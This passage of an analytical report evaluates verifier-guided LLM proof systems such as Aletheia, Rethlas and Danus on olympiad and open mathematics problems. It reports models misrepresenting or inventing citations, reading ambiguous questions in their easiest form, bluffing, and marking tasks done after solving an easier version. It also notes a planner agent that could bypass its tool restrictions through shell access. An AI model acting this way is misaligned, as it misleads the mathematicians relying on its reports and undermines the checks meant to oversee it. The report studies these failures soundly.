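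A 4 × 4 grid is enough to refute this claim. Each letter below marks one tile, and a dash marks an uncovered square.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | – | B | B |
| Row 2 | A | C | C | – |
| Row 3 | – | C | C | D |
| Row 4 | E | E | – | D |

Tile C lies to the left of the uncovered square in row 2 and to the right of the one in row 3. The grid needs only five tiles, but Gemini's argument implies that it needs six. A good report under the verifier's instructions would quote the false claim, classify it as a critical error and skip the rest of the lower-bound proof. It would still check the construction with 4,048 tiles, which is valid and does not depend on the claim.

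The other two proofs fail in different places. Grok-4 put the uncovered squares on the diagonal and showed that this arrangement needs 4,048 tiles, but never showed that other arrangements need at least as many. GPT-5 chose 2N − 2 squares and argued that no tile can contain two of them. It checked the pairs in only one order and wrongly assumed that the reverse order followed by symmetry. In the grid above, tile C contains two of GPT-5's chosen squares, at row 2, column 2 and row 3, column 3.

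Huang and Yang describe the result as a failure to solve the problem but do not say whether the verifier accepted these proofs, which affects how reliable the system was. If the verifier rejected them, the system abstained correctly and every proof it accepted was correct. If the verifier accepted them, it passed a critical error five times, and only five of the six accepted proofs were correct.

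### The scores

The later version of the paper compares the loop with a baseline in which each model writes 32 candidate solutions to a problem and is scored only on the one selected as best. Each IMO problem is worth seven points and the maximum total is 42, so the percentages convert to points as follows.

| Model | Selected from 32 candidates | Equivalent points out of 42 | Problems solved with the loop |
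|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 13.3 | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 9.0 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 16.0 | 5 of 6 |

The paper gives the loop's score as about 85.7%, which does not match five solutions out of six (35 of 42 points, or 83.3%). A score of 85.7% corresponds to 36 points, which would require one point for partial work on Problem 6. The paper does not explain the figure, so "five of six" is the safer way to state the result. The extra point would make little difference to a gap of about 20 points or more.

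Outside evaluators also tested the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, while the base model alone scored 57.7%. This is the stronger evidence that the loop improves contest proofs, because the test used a different set of problems and did not depend on the developers' judgment of their own proofs.

### How much of the gain comes from correction

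Huang and Yang's comparison supports the claim that their whole procedure does much better than selecting from 32 single attempts. It doesn't separate the effect of verification from those of longer reasoning and repeated runs, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that the verifier-guided loop was essential for obtaining rigorous proofs.

A run that needs no corrections takes one call to write, one to improve and five to check. Each round of correction adds at least two more. At a limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, those seven calls can use up to about 229,000 tokens, while writing the baseline's 32 candidates can use up to about a million. A single run could therefore use fewer tokens than the baseline. But the researchers ran the procedure "some number of times" to obtain a correct solution and do not give the number. Five runs without corrections would take 35 calls, so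 the total token use could be well above the baseline's.

Each baseline candidate also has to fit into one call, so writing more candidates may never produce a proof that needs more reasoning than one call allows. The loop carries a partial solution from one call to the next, so it can exceed that limit even if the verifier contributes nothing. A fair test would include a version that repeatedly asks the model to continue and improve its work, with the same number of tokens but no bug reports. The university contest results have the same limitation, since the loop made several calls for each problem.

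It is also unclear how often the loop accepted a wrong proof before it produced a right one. If the researchers had to discard invalid proofs that the loop had accepted, they did part of the verifier's work themselves. The scores therefore show the share of problems solved, but not how often an accepted proof was correct.

A smaller complication is that, in the first two versions of the paper, the prompt for Problem 1 suggested induction and the prompt for Problem 2 suggested analytic geometry. Huang and Yang argued that such general hints only shorten the search, since a larger system would try these standard methods anyway. They later solved both problems without hints, using more sampling. This supports their argument, but without the number of runs, it is unclear how much the hints shortened the search.

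Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's reliability either. They had used it since well before the contest and offer only qualitative observations. In their experience, it seldom missed a critical error, and a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. Passages it flagged as critical errors were not always fatally wrong, but they almost always needed some revision.

These impressions suggest that the verifier catches errors at a high rate and raises a moderate number of unnecessary objections. They cannot show whether it misses some errors every time, because running it again helps only with errors that it catches some of the time.

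### From contests to open conjectures

Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese company RedNote has since earned full marks at the 2026 IMO, a year after Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. Huawei's Celia also earned a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), while only seven of the 666 human contestants did. Four more models scored 42 in an informal test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Solving five problems is no longer remarkable, and IMO scores barely separate the leading systems.

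In autumn 2025, Le Duc and Liberti tested one loop on both contest problems and open conjectures (*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*). GPT-5 served as both prover and verifier and could run Python code. Two verifiers with slightly different prompts checked each proof in turn, and the prover had up to 15 rounds to pass both checks.

Every call used a new instance of the model, which received only the theorem, the current proof and, in the prover's case, the verifiers' objections. Le Duc and Liberti did this to keep the context short, and because they suspected that a prover given its earlier reasoning would be less likely to explore new ideas. The verifiers had to explain every logical flaw without suggesting a repair, and to reject any proof that appealed to the status of a result in the literature.

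The plan was for GPT-5 to translate the proof into Lean after the verifiers accepted it. A person would then have to check only that the formal premises and conclusion matched the original theorem, and Lean would check the steps between them.

The 66 conjectures concern cyclic numbers. A positive integer n is cyclic if it shares no factor greater than 1 with φ(n), the number of positive integers up to n that share no such factor with n. For example, 15 is cyclic because φ(15) = 8, but 21 is not, because φ(21) = 12 and both 12 and 21 are divisible by 3. Every prime is cyclic, and many of the conjectures adapt known results or open questions about primes.

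| | 2025 IMO | Cyclic numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 6 | 66 |
| Proofs or refutations accepted by the loop | 5 | 20 |
| Accepted in the first round | 0 | 6 |
| Most rounds needed | 9 | 15 |
| Judged correct by the researchers | 5 | 13 |
| Judged incorrect by the researchers | 0 | 2 |
| Awaiting a repeat run | 0 | 5 |
| Marked as certified in Lean | 1 | 5 |

The loop again failed on Problem 6 of the IMO, even with access to Python. On the other five problems, the verifiers accepted each proof only after at least two corrections. For six of the conjectures, they accepted the first proof or refutation. A single query to GPT-5 would also have produced those arguments, so the verifiers served only as a filter. Le Duc and Liberti report no baseline with GPT-5 alone.

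The loop returned nothing for 46 of the 66 conjectures, an abstention rate of 70%. Some of these runs may have ended for technical reasons, since the program stopped after five server errors. The researchers had assessed 15 of the accepted arguments and judged 13 correct, which would be a conditional accuracy of 87%. But neither researcher specializes in analytic number theory, and experts have since invalidated some of the proofs that the two had believed. The true figure is therefore lower, and the paper opens with a warning that readers should not yet take any of its proofs as correct.

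The loop also settled fewer new conjectures than the paper's headline suggests. Le Duc and Liberti write that 17 of the 20 were previously open, but they also list five that the mathematician Carl Pomerance had already resolved, which leaves 15. Some of the remaining results are partial. For two conjectures, the loop proved the claim only for all sufficiently large numbers, without finding the threshold. One refutation relied on a single exception among finitely many and did not answer the more interesting question of what happens for large numbers.

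Lean did not resolve the uncertainty, because translating the proofs was harder than the researchers had expected. GPT-5's Lean code was so incomplete that people had to write most of it. To save work, the researchers at first let OpenAI's coding agent Codex replace any step it could find on the web with an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If any of these axioms was false or misquoted, the resulting certificate could be worthless.

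The researchers marked the prose proof of Conjecture 14 as incorrect but its Lean version as certified. The Lean proof may have used a valid argument that the prose did not, or it may have assumed the faulty step as an axiom. To find out which, someone would have to read the Lean code, including its axioms, but in the protocol's final check, humans review only the premises and the conclusion.

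## Aletheia: a loop applied to open research problems

Le Duc and Liberti could not say with confidence how many of their loop's proofs were right. Google DeepMind had many more specialists to consult when it ran its own agent, Aletheia, on 700 open problems in December 2025, and it published both the failures and successes. The results are some of the clearest evidence of how often a loop accepts a wrong proof in research mathematics.

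The agent is named after the Greek goddess of truth, a reference to its verifier. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers.

### Three verdicts

The generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, and the verifier gives one of three verdicts. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) explains that a solution judged correct becomes the final output, one that needs only minor fixes goes to the reviser and then back to the verifier, and one with critical flaws sends the generator back to the start. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit, in which case Aletheia can report that it found no solution.

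Huang and Yang's loop tries to correct the proofs its verifier rejects, and starts again only if serious faults persist. Aletheia's verifier can send a proof with a critical flaw straight back to the generator, which avoids repairs that cannot succeed. But this makes the agent more dependent on a single verdict. If the verifier mistakes a repairable gap for a critical flaw, the agent can discard a nearly finished proof.

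The verifier works in a fresh context. Feng and colleagues proposed two hypotheses for why this helps but did not establish which is correct. One is that training has taught the model to bluff. In that case, training that rewards honest self-assessment, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, could make a separate verifier less necessary. The other is that a long chain of reasoning makes a false conclusion look well supported, in which case a fresh context would help even a model that does not bluff.

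### What search and code add

Aletheia uses Google Search and web browsing. Training with these tools shifted its citation errors from inventing papers to misquoting real ones. Feng and colleagues also observe that the model tends to misrepresent genuine references in order to claim a solution. Citations therefore need the closest checking when the hardest step of a solution relies on them.

Python code helped little, and the team suggests that further gains in calculation may need more specialized tools.

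### Benchmarks with the unanswered problems included

The team compared Aletheia with Deep Think on two sets of problems. IMO-ProofBench Advanced contains 30 olympiad-style problems, which Aletheia attempted without tools. FutureMath Basic is Google DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises. Human experts graded the answers to both sets.

| | IMO-ProofBench Advanced | FutureMath Basic |
|---|---|---|
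| Share of problems Aletheia answered | 29 of 30 | under 60% |
| Aletheia's score on the problems it answered | 96% | over 82% |
| Aletheia's score on all problems | 93% | about 46% |
| Deep Think's best score on all problems | about 90% | about 38% |

These figures imply that, out of a hundred PhD-level exercises, Aletheia would answer about 46 correctly, answer 10 incorrectly and abstain on 44. The conditional accuracy of 82% would be a misleading summary of its ability because it excludes the abstentions.

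Abstention cannot explain the whole advantage, because Aletheia also solved about eight percentage points more of the exercises than Deep Think. The size of this gain is uncertain because Deep Think's score fluctuated as its compute increased, and the team ran it only once per problem at each setting.

Aletheia's advantage doesn't seem to come from extra computation, since it outperformed Deep Think even when Deep Think used a similar or larger amount of compute. Huang and Yang's experiments didn't include this comparison. The amounts of compute can be matched only approximately because nobody can fix in advance how many rounds the loop will need.

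Extra compute had already greatly improved Deep Think's results on contest problems. The January 2026 version needed about a hundredth of the compute that the July 2025 version had used to reach the same olympiad score. With a very large amount of compute, it also solved Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, which Huang and Yang's loop had failed to solve with any of its three models, though the problem had been public for six months by then. But accuracy on the PhD-level exercises remained much lower, and mathematicians who examined the model's work found that mistakes and invented facts limited it on longer arguments. The team concluded that extra compute alone would not be enough for research.

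### Seven hundred Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running Aletheia, from December 2 to 9, 2025, on all 700 problems by Paul Erdős then listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. The site lists a problem as open if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found none.

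| Stage | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Listed as open | 700 |
| Aletheia returned a candidate solution | 212 |
| Mathematicians could grade the solution as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and addressed the intended question | 13 |
| New solution to all or part of the problem | 4 |

Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed the solutions to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined more carefully. Speed mattered more than precision in the first stage, so the graders may have misjudged a few solutions.

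Aletheia abstained on 488 problems, or 70%, coincidentally the same rate as in Le Duc and Liberti's experiment. Its accuracy on the 200 gradable answers was 31.5% counting any valid proof, and 6.5% counting only valid proofs that also answered the intended question.

The verifier still saved the mathematicians a great deal of work. Excluding 12 answers too ambiguous to grade, Aletheia had no correct proof for 625 problems. It declined 488 of them and returned flawed proofs for the other 137, or 22%. The flawed proofs outnumbered the correct ones by more than two to one because Aletheia could solve so few of the problems.

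The drop from over 82% on the PhD-level exercises to 31.5% on the Erdős problems could have occurred without the verifier becoming less accurate. The odds that an accepted proof is valid equal the odds that a candidate is valid multiplied by s/f, where s is the chance that a valid proof passes and f is the chance that an invalid one does. The odds for accepted proofs were about 4.6 to 1 on the exercises and 0.46 to 1 on the Erdős problems. If s/f stayed the same, a tenfold fall in the odds for candidates would explain the whole difference, for example if the valid share fell from 50% to 9%. The base model probably contributed too, because the Erdős run used a version from November 2025 that Feng and colleagues describe as substantially weaker than the one from January 2026.

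#### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fifty of the 63 technically correct proofs did not answer the question as intended, often because Aletheia interpreted it in a way that made it trivial. Many of these misreadings arose because mathematicians use some terms in more than one way and Aletheia had not received the website's list of conventions.

One such term was "convolution", an operation that combines two functions f and g. The additive convolution at n is the sum of f(a)g(b) over all pairs of positive integers with a + b = n. The Dirichlet convolution takes the same sum over pairs with ab = n. If both functions always equal 1, the additive convolution at 6 is 5, because there are five ways to write 6 as an ordered sum of two positive integers. The Dirichlet convolution at 6 is 4, the number of divisors of 6. A question about one operation may be hard when the same question about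 the other is easy, and a valid proof for the wrong operation does not settle the original question.

Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem, Problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed. Neither Lean nor a verifier that compares a proof with the given statement can catch such a mistake.

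Feng and colleagues note that Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer. The loop may strengthen this tendency, because a proof of the trivial reading is likely to pass verification, while an attempt at the hard reading will usually fail and make the generator try again.

#### How much was new

For five of the 13 remaining problems, Aletheia found a solution in an existing paper. For four more, it produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one in the literature. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089. The team found no sign in Aletheia's reasoning logs that it had copied these solutions. It may still have learned them in training, a risk the researchers call "subconscious plagiarism".

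That left complete solutions to Problems 652 and 1051 and partial solutions to Problems 654 and 1040. The team had at one point counted nine new results. None was dropped because of an error in a proof; the number fell only because people found earlier solutions or discovered that a question was not the intended one. The team spent longer establishing what the questions were intended to mean and whether the results were new than checking the mathematics.

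The team's experts judged that none of the four results would merit a research paper by itself and that the solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from known theorems. Problem 1051, about whether certain rapidly converging series have irrational sums, is more interesting. Mathematicians working with Aletheia and Deep Think later generalized the result in a research paper.

Even for this proof, only four of the five graders accepted Aletheia's first version. The fifth rejected it because it justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems" for linear recurrences. The graders still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a proof from another run.

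### The base model without the loop

To see what the agent added, the team gave Deep Think the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think used the same base model and about twice as much compute per problem on average, and it solved eight. This choice of problems favors Aletheia, so the result is weaker evidence for the loop than it appears. Suppose that two equally good systems each solve 13 of the 700 problems, with eight in common. Either system would score 8 out of 13 when tested on the problems the other had solved.

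A fair test would give both systems all 700 problems, or a random sample of them, and count flawed answers as well as correct ones. The verifier is there largely to prevent flawed answers, and a test that includes only Aletheia's successes cannot measure how well it does this.

Aletheia's advantage over Deep Think on these 13 problems may owe more to searching the literature than to checking and revising proofs. Four of Deep Think's five failures were on problems that Aletheia had answered by finding a solution in the literature. Deep Think solved seven of the eight problems for which Aletheia had produced its own argument, including three of the four with new results.

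A second comparison gave Aletheia and Deep Think similar total compute and used questions from five research papers to which either system had contributed. Deep Think reproduced the contribution to one paper and essentially reproduced the contribution to another. For a third, it proved a bound that was satisfactory but less sharp than Aletheia's. For a fourth, on models of gas molecules that repel one another, it answered the first question but not the more important second one.

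Deep Think failed on all three questions behind the fifth paper, which contains Aletheia's most substantial autonomous result. Three mathematicians had defined certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights, but could calculate them only in some cases. Aletheia calculated them in general, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the three mathematicians. A human wrote the paper, but all the mathematical content came from Aletheia.

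These questions are also a selection of successes. Three of the papers came from a wider effort to test the models on research problems, and the models made no progress by themselves on most of those problems.

### First Proof in February 2026

The first round of First Proof was a cleaner test for the team, because other people had chosen the problems. The ten questions came from the organizers' research, and most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. The organizers released the questions on February 5 and their own proofs at the end of February 13.

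In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia twice, with a different base model each time. They pasted in the questions unchanged and did not intervene while it worked. They then prompted Deep Think to check each output again and pass, reject or repair the solution. At least two mathematicians assessed each problem's solutions, and some of these mathematicians had ties to Google. A solution counted as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions.

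| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Aletheia's headline result is six of ten problems solved, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of two runs solved it. Both runs abstained on the other four. The runs returned 12 solutions in total, and experts judged three of them wrong or inadequate, for a conditional accuracy of 75%. Run A solved 40% of the problems with a conditional accuracy of 67%, and run B solved 50% with a conditional accuracy of 83%.

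The count of six also depends on someone choosing the right solution where the runs differ. A user who picked a solution at random for each problem would get 4.5 correct on average. The team drew on its own mathematical knowledge to choose its preferred solutions.

#### What the extra check missed

The additional check removed one solution, run B's answer to Problem 3, which the summary table lists as "No output". It missed all three faulty solutions that remained. It passed run B's answer to Problem 5 and run A's answer to Problem 8 as correct, and revised run A's answer to Problem 7 without removing the critical error. It also passed run A's proof for Problem 2 unchanged, although two citations lacked the exact theorem numbers that the prompt required. Experts found no other flaws in that proof.

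In Problem 5, run B used an outdated definition of the "slice filtration". The experts classified the answer as a misinterpretation and did not check the rest of the mathematics.

The error in Problem 7 is subtler. The proof concerns a space with a symmetry that moves every point and returns it to its place when applied twice. From this symmetry, it derives that the space's Euler characteristic, a number one can calculate by counting its pieces with alternating signs, is even. This is valid for a space with finitely many pieces, because the symmetry sorts them into pairs, but the proof never establishes the finiteness conditions that the step needs.

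*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used this proof to test another verifier and explains why the flaw is hard to catch. GPT-5.4 struggled to formulate a precise refutation because explicit counterexamples are scarce on the web and the model had not learned any. It could also easily object instead to the proof's convention about Lie groups, which specialists accept in this context but which does not hold in general. The researchers had to state the convention explicitly and remove a second, dependent argument before they could test whether their verifier would find the real error.

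#### The dispute over Problem 8

Three specialists in symplectic geometry had approved run B's solution to Problem 8 before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then expressed doubts, so the team asked for more opinions. In the end, it consulted seven people, four of them specialists and three from neighboring fields. Three of the specialists and two of the others accepted the proof, while one from each group considered it incomplete.

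None of the experts found a false step. The proof has to smooth a surface made of flat pieces, first near the corners and then by extending the smoothing along the edges, but it only sketches the second step. The experts essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether filling this gap would count as a minor revision. Under the stricter view, Aletheia solved five problems instead of six, and four of its 12 solutions failed.

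Human grading had other weaknesses. The team sent its provisional grades for nine of the solutions to First Proof just before the deadline, and three of the nine later changed. Three experts had approved run A's solution to Problem 8 after a quick reading, but a closer reading revealed gaps. The team had guessed that run B's proof for Problem 7 was wrong, partly because the team lacked the expertise to check it. The third change corrected a misunderstanding between an expert and the lead author.

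#### The other entrants

OpenAI described an internal model's solutions to six problems as "highly likely" to be correct. Experts soon found a flaw in the solution to Problem 2, but Feng and colleagues understand that the experts consider the other five correct. OpenAI also estimated that at least five were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). The company acknowledged that people had guided the model but did not disclose how, so this result is not directly comparable with Aletheia's.

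Researchers at Cursor, a coding software company, produced a correct autonomous solution to Problem 6. Among public models, GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved Problems 9 and 10 in the organizers' own tests. If Problem 8 counts as solved, AI systems together solved every problem except 1 and 3. The organizers did not formally grade this round.

#### Progress since the Erdős run

Both of Aletheia's First Proof runs used better base models and an improved harness. Conditional accuracy rose from 31.5% on the Erdős problems to 75% on First Proof, but the improvements don't account for the whole increase, because every First Proof problem had a known proof of at most five pages. Run B's solution to Problem 7 is the best evidence of greater ability. The question had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, and Aletheia's proof differs enough from the human one that the team wrote it up as a separate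 paper. Problem 7 also required by far the most computation of the six problems, because the generator used much more and the solutions took more rounds to pass the verifier.

Aletheia's score on IMO-ProofBench Advanced rose from 93% to 95% with the February 2026 base model. Other systems have since achieved more on open problems. Liu reports that on August 1, 2026, OpenAI published results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. They concerned ten open questions, some from mathematics and others from theoretical computer science, and each result came with a Lean certificate.

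### First Proof's second round in June 2026

In the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to grade the results. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections the referee would trust a specialist to make without a further check.

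The organizers accepted only public models and harnesses built on them, and Aletheia did not take part. Abouzaid and colleagues report these results for the four systems that did.

| System | Main base model | Solutions returned | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
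| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one query per problem | none added | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not, and did at least as well on every problem for which it returned a solution. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from answering Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved, so it might otherwise have solved seven. Momus used a different base model and had technical faults, so its result is weak evidence about its design.

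A mathematician could have bought 27 sets of answers from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for the cost of ProofCouncil's run. Some of them might have contained the two missing solutions, but the mathematician would have had about 270 proofs to check.

ProofCouncil also made fewer false citations. The referees found references that were wrong, irrelevant or invented in two of its nine solutions and in seven of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced its answer from a theorem essentially equivalent to the question, which it attributed to a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. Both systems' proofs for Problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, but ProofCouncil did not cite it and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background for another part of the argument.

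The systems rarely abstained, and OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof. In some cases, though, the systems acknowledged that their solutions were incomplete. Problem 5, which asked whether a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution, shows why this matters to readers. ProofCouncil proved that it does, using a new method that all three referees rated essentially flawless. The UCLA harness listed conditions that would imply the result but acknowledged that it had not proved any of them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete, but it had misquoted a theorem that holds "almost everywhere", which allows for exceptions, as one that holds everywhere. The referees rejected the UCLA and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solutions, and noted that someone outside the field would have had trouble finding ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's error.

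## Rethlas, Danus and Pharos: adding planning and shared memory

Aletheia's loop handles one solution at a time. A proof that needs hundreds of lemmas, or a problem with several plausible lines of attack, requires a way to divide and track the work. A team centered at Peking University has built three open-source systems that add this in stages. Rethlas, from April 2026, is a single loop that keeps a notebook. Danus, from July, runs several such loops in parallel and pools the results that the verifier accepts. Pharos, from September, is a redesign of Danus for stronger models. Most of the evidence comes from people who helped build the systems, including Shurui Liu, whose notes compare all three with their base models.

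### Rethlas: an author with a notebook

Rethlas's generator writes a blueprint, a document of lemmas and proofs that ends with the target theorem in its original wording. The verifier receives only the blueprint and its references. It returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps, and hints for repair. The loop repeats until both lists are empty.

The generator keeps its context from one round to the next, including partial progress and failed ideas. The verifier starts with a fresh context for each submission. Le Duc and Liberti, by contrast, also gave their prover a fresh context in every round.

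Rethlas also keeps searchable notes on examples, counterexamples, failed approaches and verification reports. When simple attempts fail, it pursues several plans in parallel and tells each subagent what went wrong in the other plans. If every plan fails, it looks for common obstacles before drafting new plans. The harness blocks literature search in odd-numbered rounds and allows it in even-numbered ones, which Liu describes as a balance between independent thought and learning from published work.

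*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how planning and search can work together. In 2014, D. D. Anderson asked whether one completeness property of certain rings implies a stronger one. Rethlas drafted three plans for a counterexample. Two failed, but while working on them it found a little-known theorem that let it turn the third into a concrete construction. It had a counterexample after about 45 minutes. Archon, the team's agent for writing Lean, then formalized the proof in about 19,000 lines. Archon had to supply details missing from the accepted blueprint, so a language model can report "no gaps" in a proof that is not detailed enough for Lean.

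*On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents eight more results on open problems and questions from published lists. Rethlas produced the proofs without human intervention, and experts then verified them. The paper reports only successes, so it cannot show how often the system fails or accepts a wrong proof.

### A rule on quotation that led to a wrong citation

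Another test concerned algebraic groups, which are groups defined by polynomial equations, such as the invertible matrices of a given size. A cocharacter is a map from the multiplicative group of nonzero numbers into such a group. Two cocharacters are conjugate if an element g of the group turns one into the other by λ ↦ gλg⁻¹. The question was whether two cocharacters that are conjugate when g may have entries in a larger number system are already conjugate in the original one. Analogously, two real matrices that are similar over the complex numbers are also similar over the real numbers.

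Specialists knew the answer in several easier cases, but the general question was not in the literature. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried through its web interface, gave a completely wrong proof. Rethlas, with GPT-5.5 as generator and GPT-5.4 as verifier, proved in 44 minutes that the answer is yes. The proof was correct except for one citation.

Liu traces the mistake to a rule that the generator must quote in full every external result it cites. The theorem it needed is in a copyrighted book, so the generator looked for a source it could quote and found a survey by two of the book's three authors. It cited a theorem in the survey whose proof refers to the right result in the book, but whose statement lacks the assertion the argument needs. Ju and colleagues add that Rethlas had tried to download the book and failed.

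The rule was supposed to make citations easier to check. Here it led the generator to cite a source it could quote instead of the one it needed. The verifier accepted the proof, although it is instructed to confirm that each cited statement exists and applies. The rule still had some value, because a reader could have found the gap by comparing the quoted statement with the step that used it.

### Why one loop was not enough

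Liu gives several reasons for moving beyond Rethlas. The system follows one main approach at a time, while a hard problem may need several that share partial results. A single document is poorly suited to storing such work, and two agents cannot safely edit it at once. The generator also rereads the whole draft in every round, including long proofs of lemmas when only the statements matter. As the draft grows, material irrelevant to the current step takes up more of the context.

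Running many copies of Rethlas would not solve these problems, because the copies would repeat one another's failures and could not use lemmas proved in other runs.

### Danus: a graph of accepted facts

In *Danus*, Jihao Liu (not the Shurui Liu who wrote the notes), Gao and colleagues (2026) replace the single document with a fact graph. A fact is a statement with a proof that the verifier has accepted, and the graph records which earlier facts each proof uses.

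Three to nine workers, which are slightly modified Rethlas generators, search in parallel. Each works on one small claim at a time, such as a lemma, a counterexample or a special case. Suppose a worker proves claim C using facts A and B. It submits the statement, the proof and the identifiers of A and B. A fresh instance of the verifier checks the argument and can look up both facts. If the verifier finds a fault, the worker revises the proof and resubmits it. Once the verifier accepts the proof, C enters the graph and every worker can build on it. If someone later finds that B is wrong, Danus revokes B, C and anything that depends on C, but keeps A.

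A main agent plans the search and assigns the tasks. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the published experiments, while the workers and the verifier ran on GPT-5.5. Every hour or two it reads the workers' logs, summarizes the state of the search and asks GPT-5.5 Pro for strategic advice. The advice goes into a shared memory, along with plans, dead ends and counterexamples. Workers can take ideas from this memory but cannot treat its contents as established. (Another system, Bolzano, also gives its agents shared notes.)

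Danus enforces these roles through the tools that each agent can call, as Liu explains.

| Permission | Main agent | Worker | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to shared memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Submit a fact | No | Yes | No |
| Decide whether to accept a fact | No | No | Yes |

The main agent, which is under the most pressure to report progress, has no tool for adding its own mathematics to the graph. This restriction is more reliable than a written instruction, which a model can overlook. However, the installation instructions let the main agent run shell commands without approval, so it might be able to alter stored files without the restricted tool.

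Danus has no preset limit on rounds. A run ends when the target theorem or its refutation enters the graph, so someone has to decide when to give up on a problem the system cannot solve.

After a successful search, the main agent turns the relevant facts into a paper. This step can introduce errors because it compresses proofs and joins facts whose statements do not quite match. Danus therefore sends each finished draft back to the verifier. In one project, the first draft misstated a key lemma although the underlying facts were sound. The verifier rejected the draft, and the main agent corrected it.

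### Five days on tangent classes

The largest published Danus run concerned matroids. A matroid is a finite set with a rule for which subsets count as independent, modeled on the linear independence of vectors. Some matroids come from complex vectors, and each of these has an associated smooth geometric space. The space has a tangent bundle, which collects the tangent directions at all its points. The task was to construct an algebraic counterpart of the tangent bundle, a "tangent class", for every matroid (apart from some degenerate ones), including those with no such space, and to prove that it has three specified properties.

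Ronnie Cheng had already solved the problem but held back the paper while the team ran its tests. Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications*, gave the same prompt to three systems. GPT-5.5 Pro produced no solution. Rethlas ran three times, but none of its drafts passed its own verifier, so it returned no answer. It had confused closely related objects, such as a matroid and the geometric space associated with it. Danus found a solution in about five days, using seven workers, about 50 hours of active running time and 13 consultations with GPT-5.5 Pro.

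The final graph contained 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 facts deep. Liu reports that the main theorem needed only 499 of them. Cheng and Liu count 664, which covers the final version of the theorem and earlier results that their paper proves in full. Depending on the count, about 79% to 84% of the accepted facts were not used in the proof. These included 849 examples and supporting calculations, 587 facts from abandoned or alternative routes to the final version, and 229 alternative proofs that could serve as cross-checks.

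The human review found two problems. First, Danus had marked the task as finished after solving an easier version that allowed fractional coordinates, although the intended class had to have whole-number coordinates. This happened partly because the prompt used the same symbol for both versions. After the mathematicians pointed out the mistake, Danus resumed work and constructed the intended class.

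The other problem was that the manuscript treated a lemma as proved without giving a valid argument for it. One of the three required properties depends on this lemma, which is true and has a short proof. The paper's main construction still works, but Danus's verifier had approved an incomplete proof.

### How one wrong fact can spread

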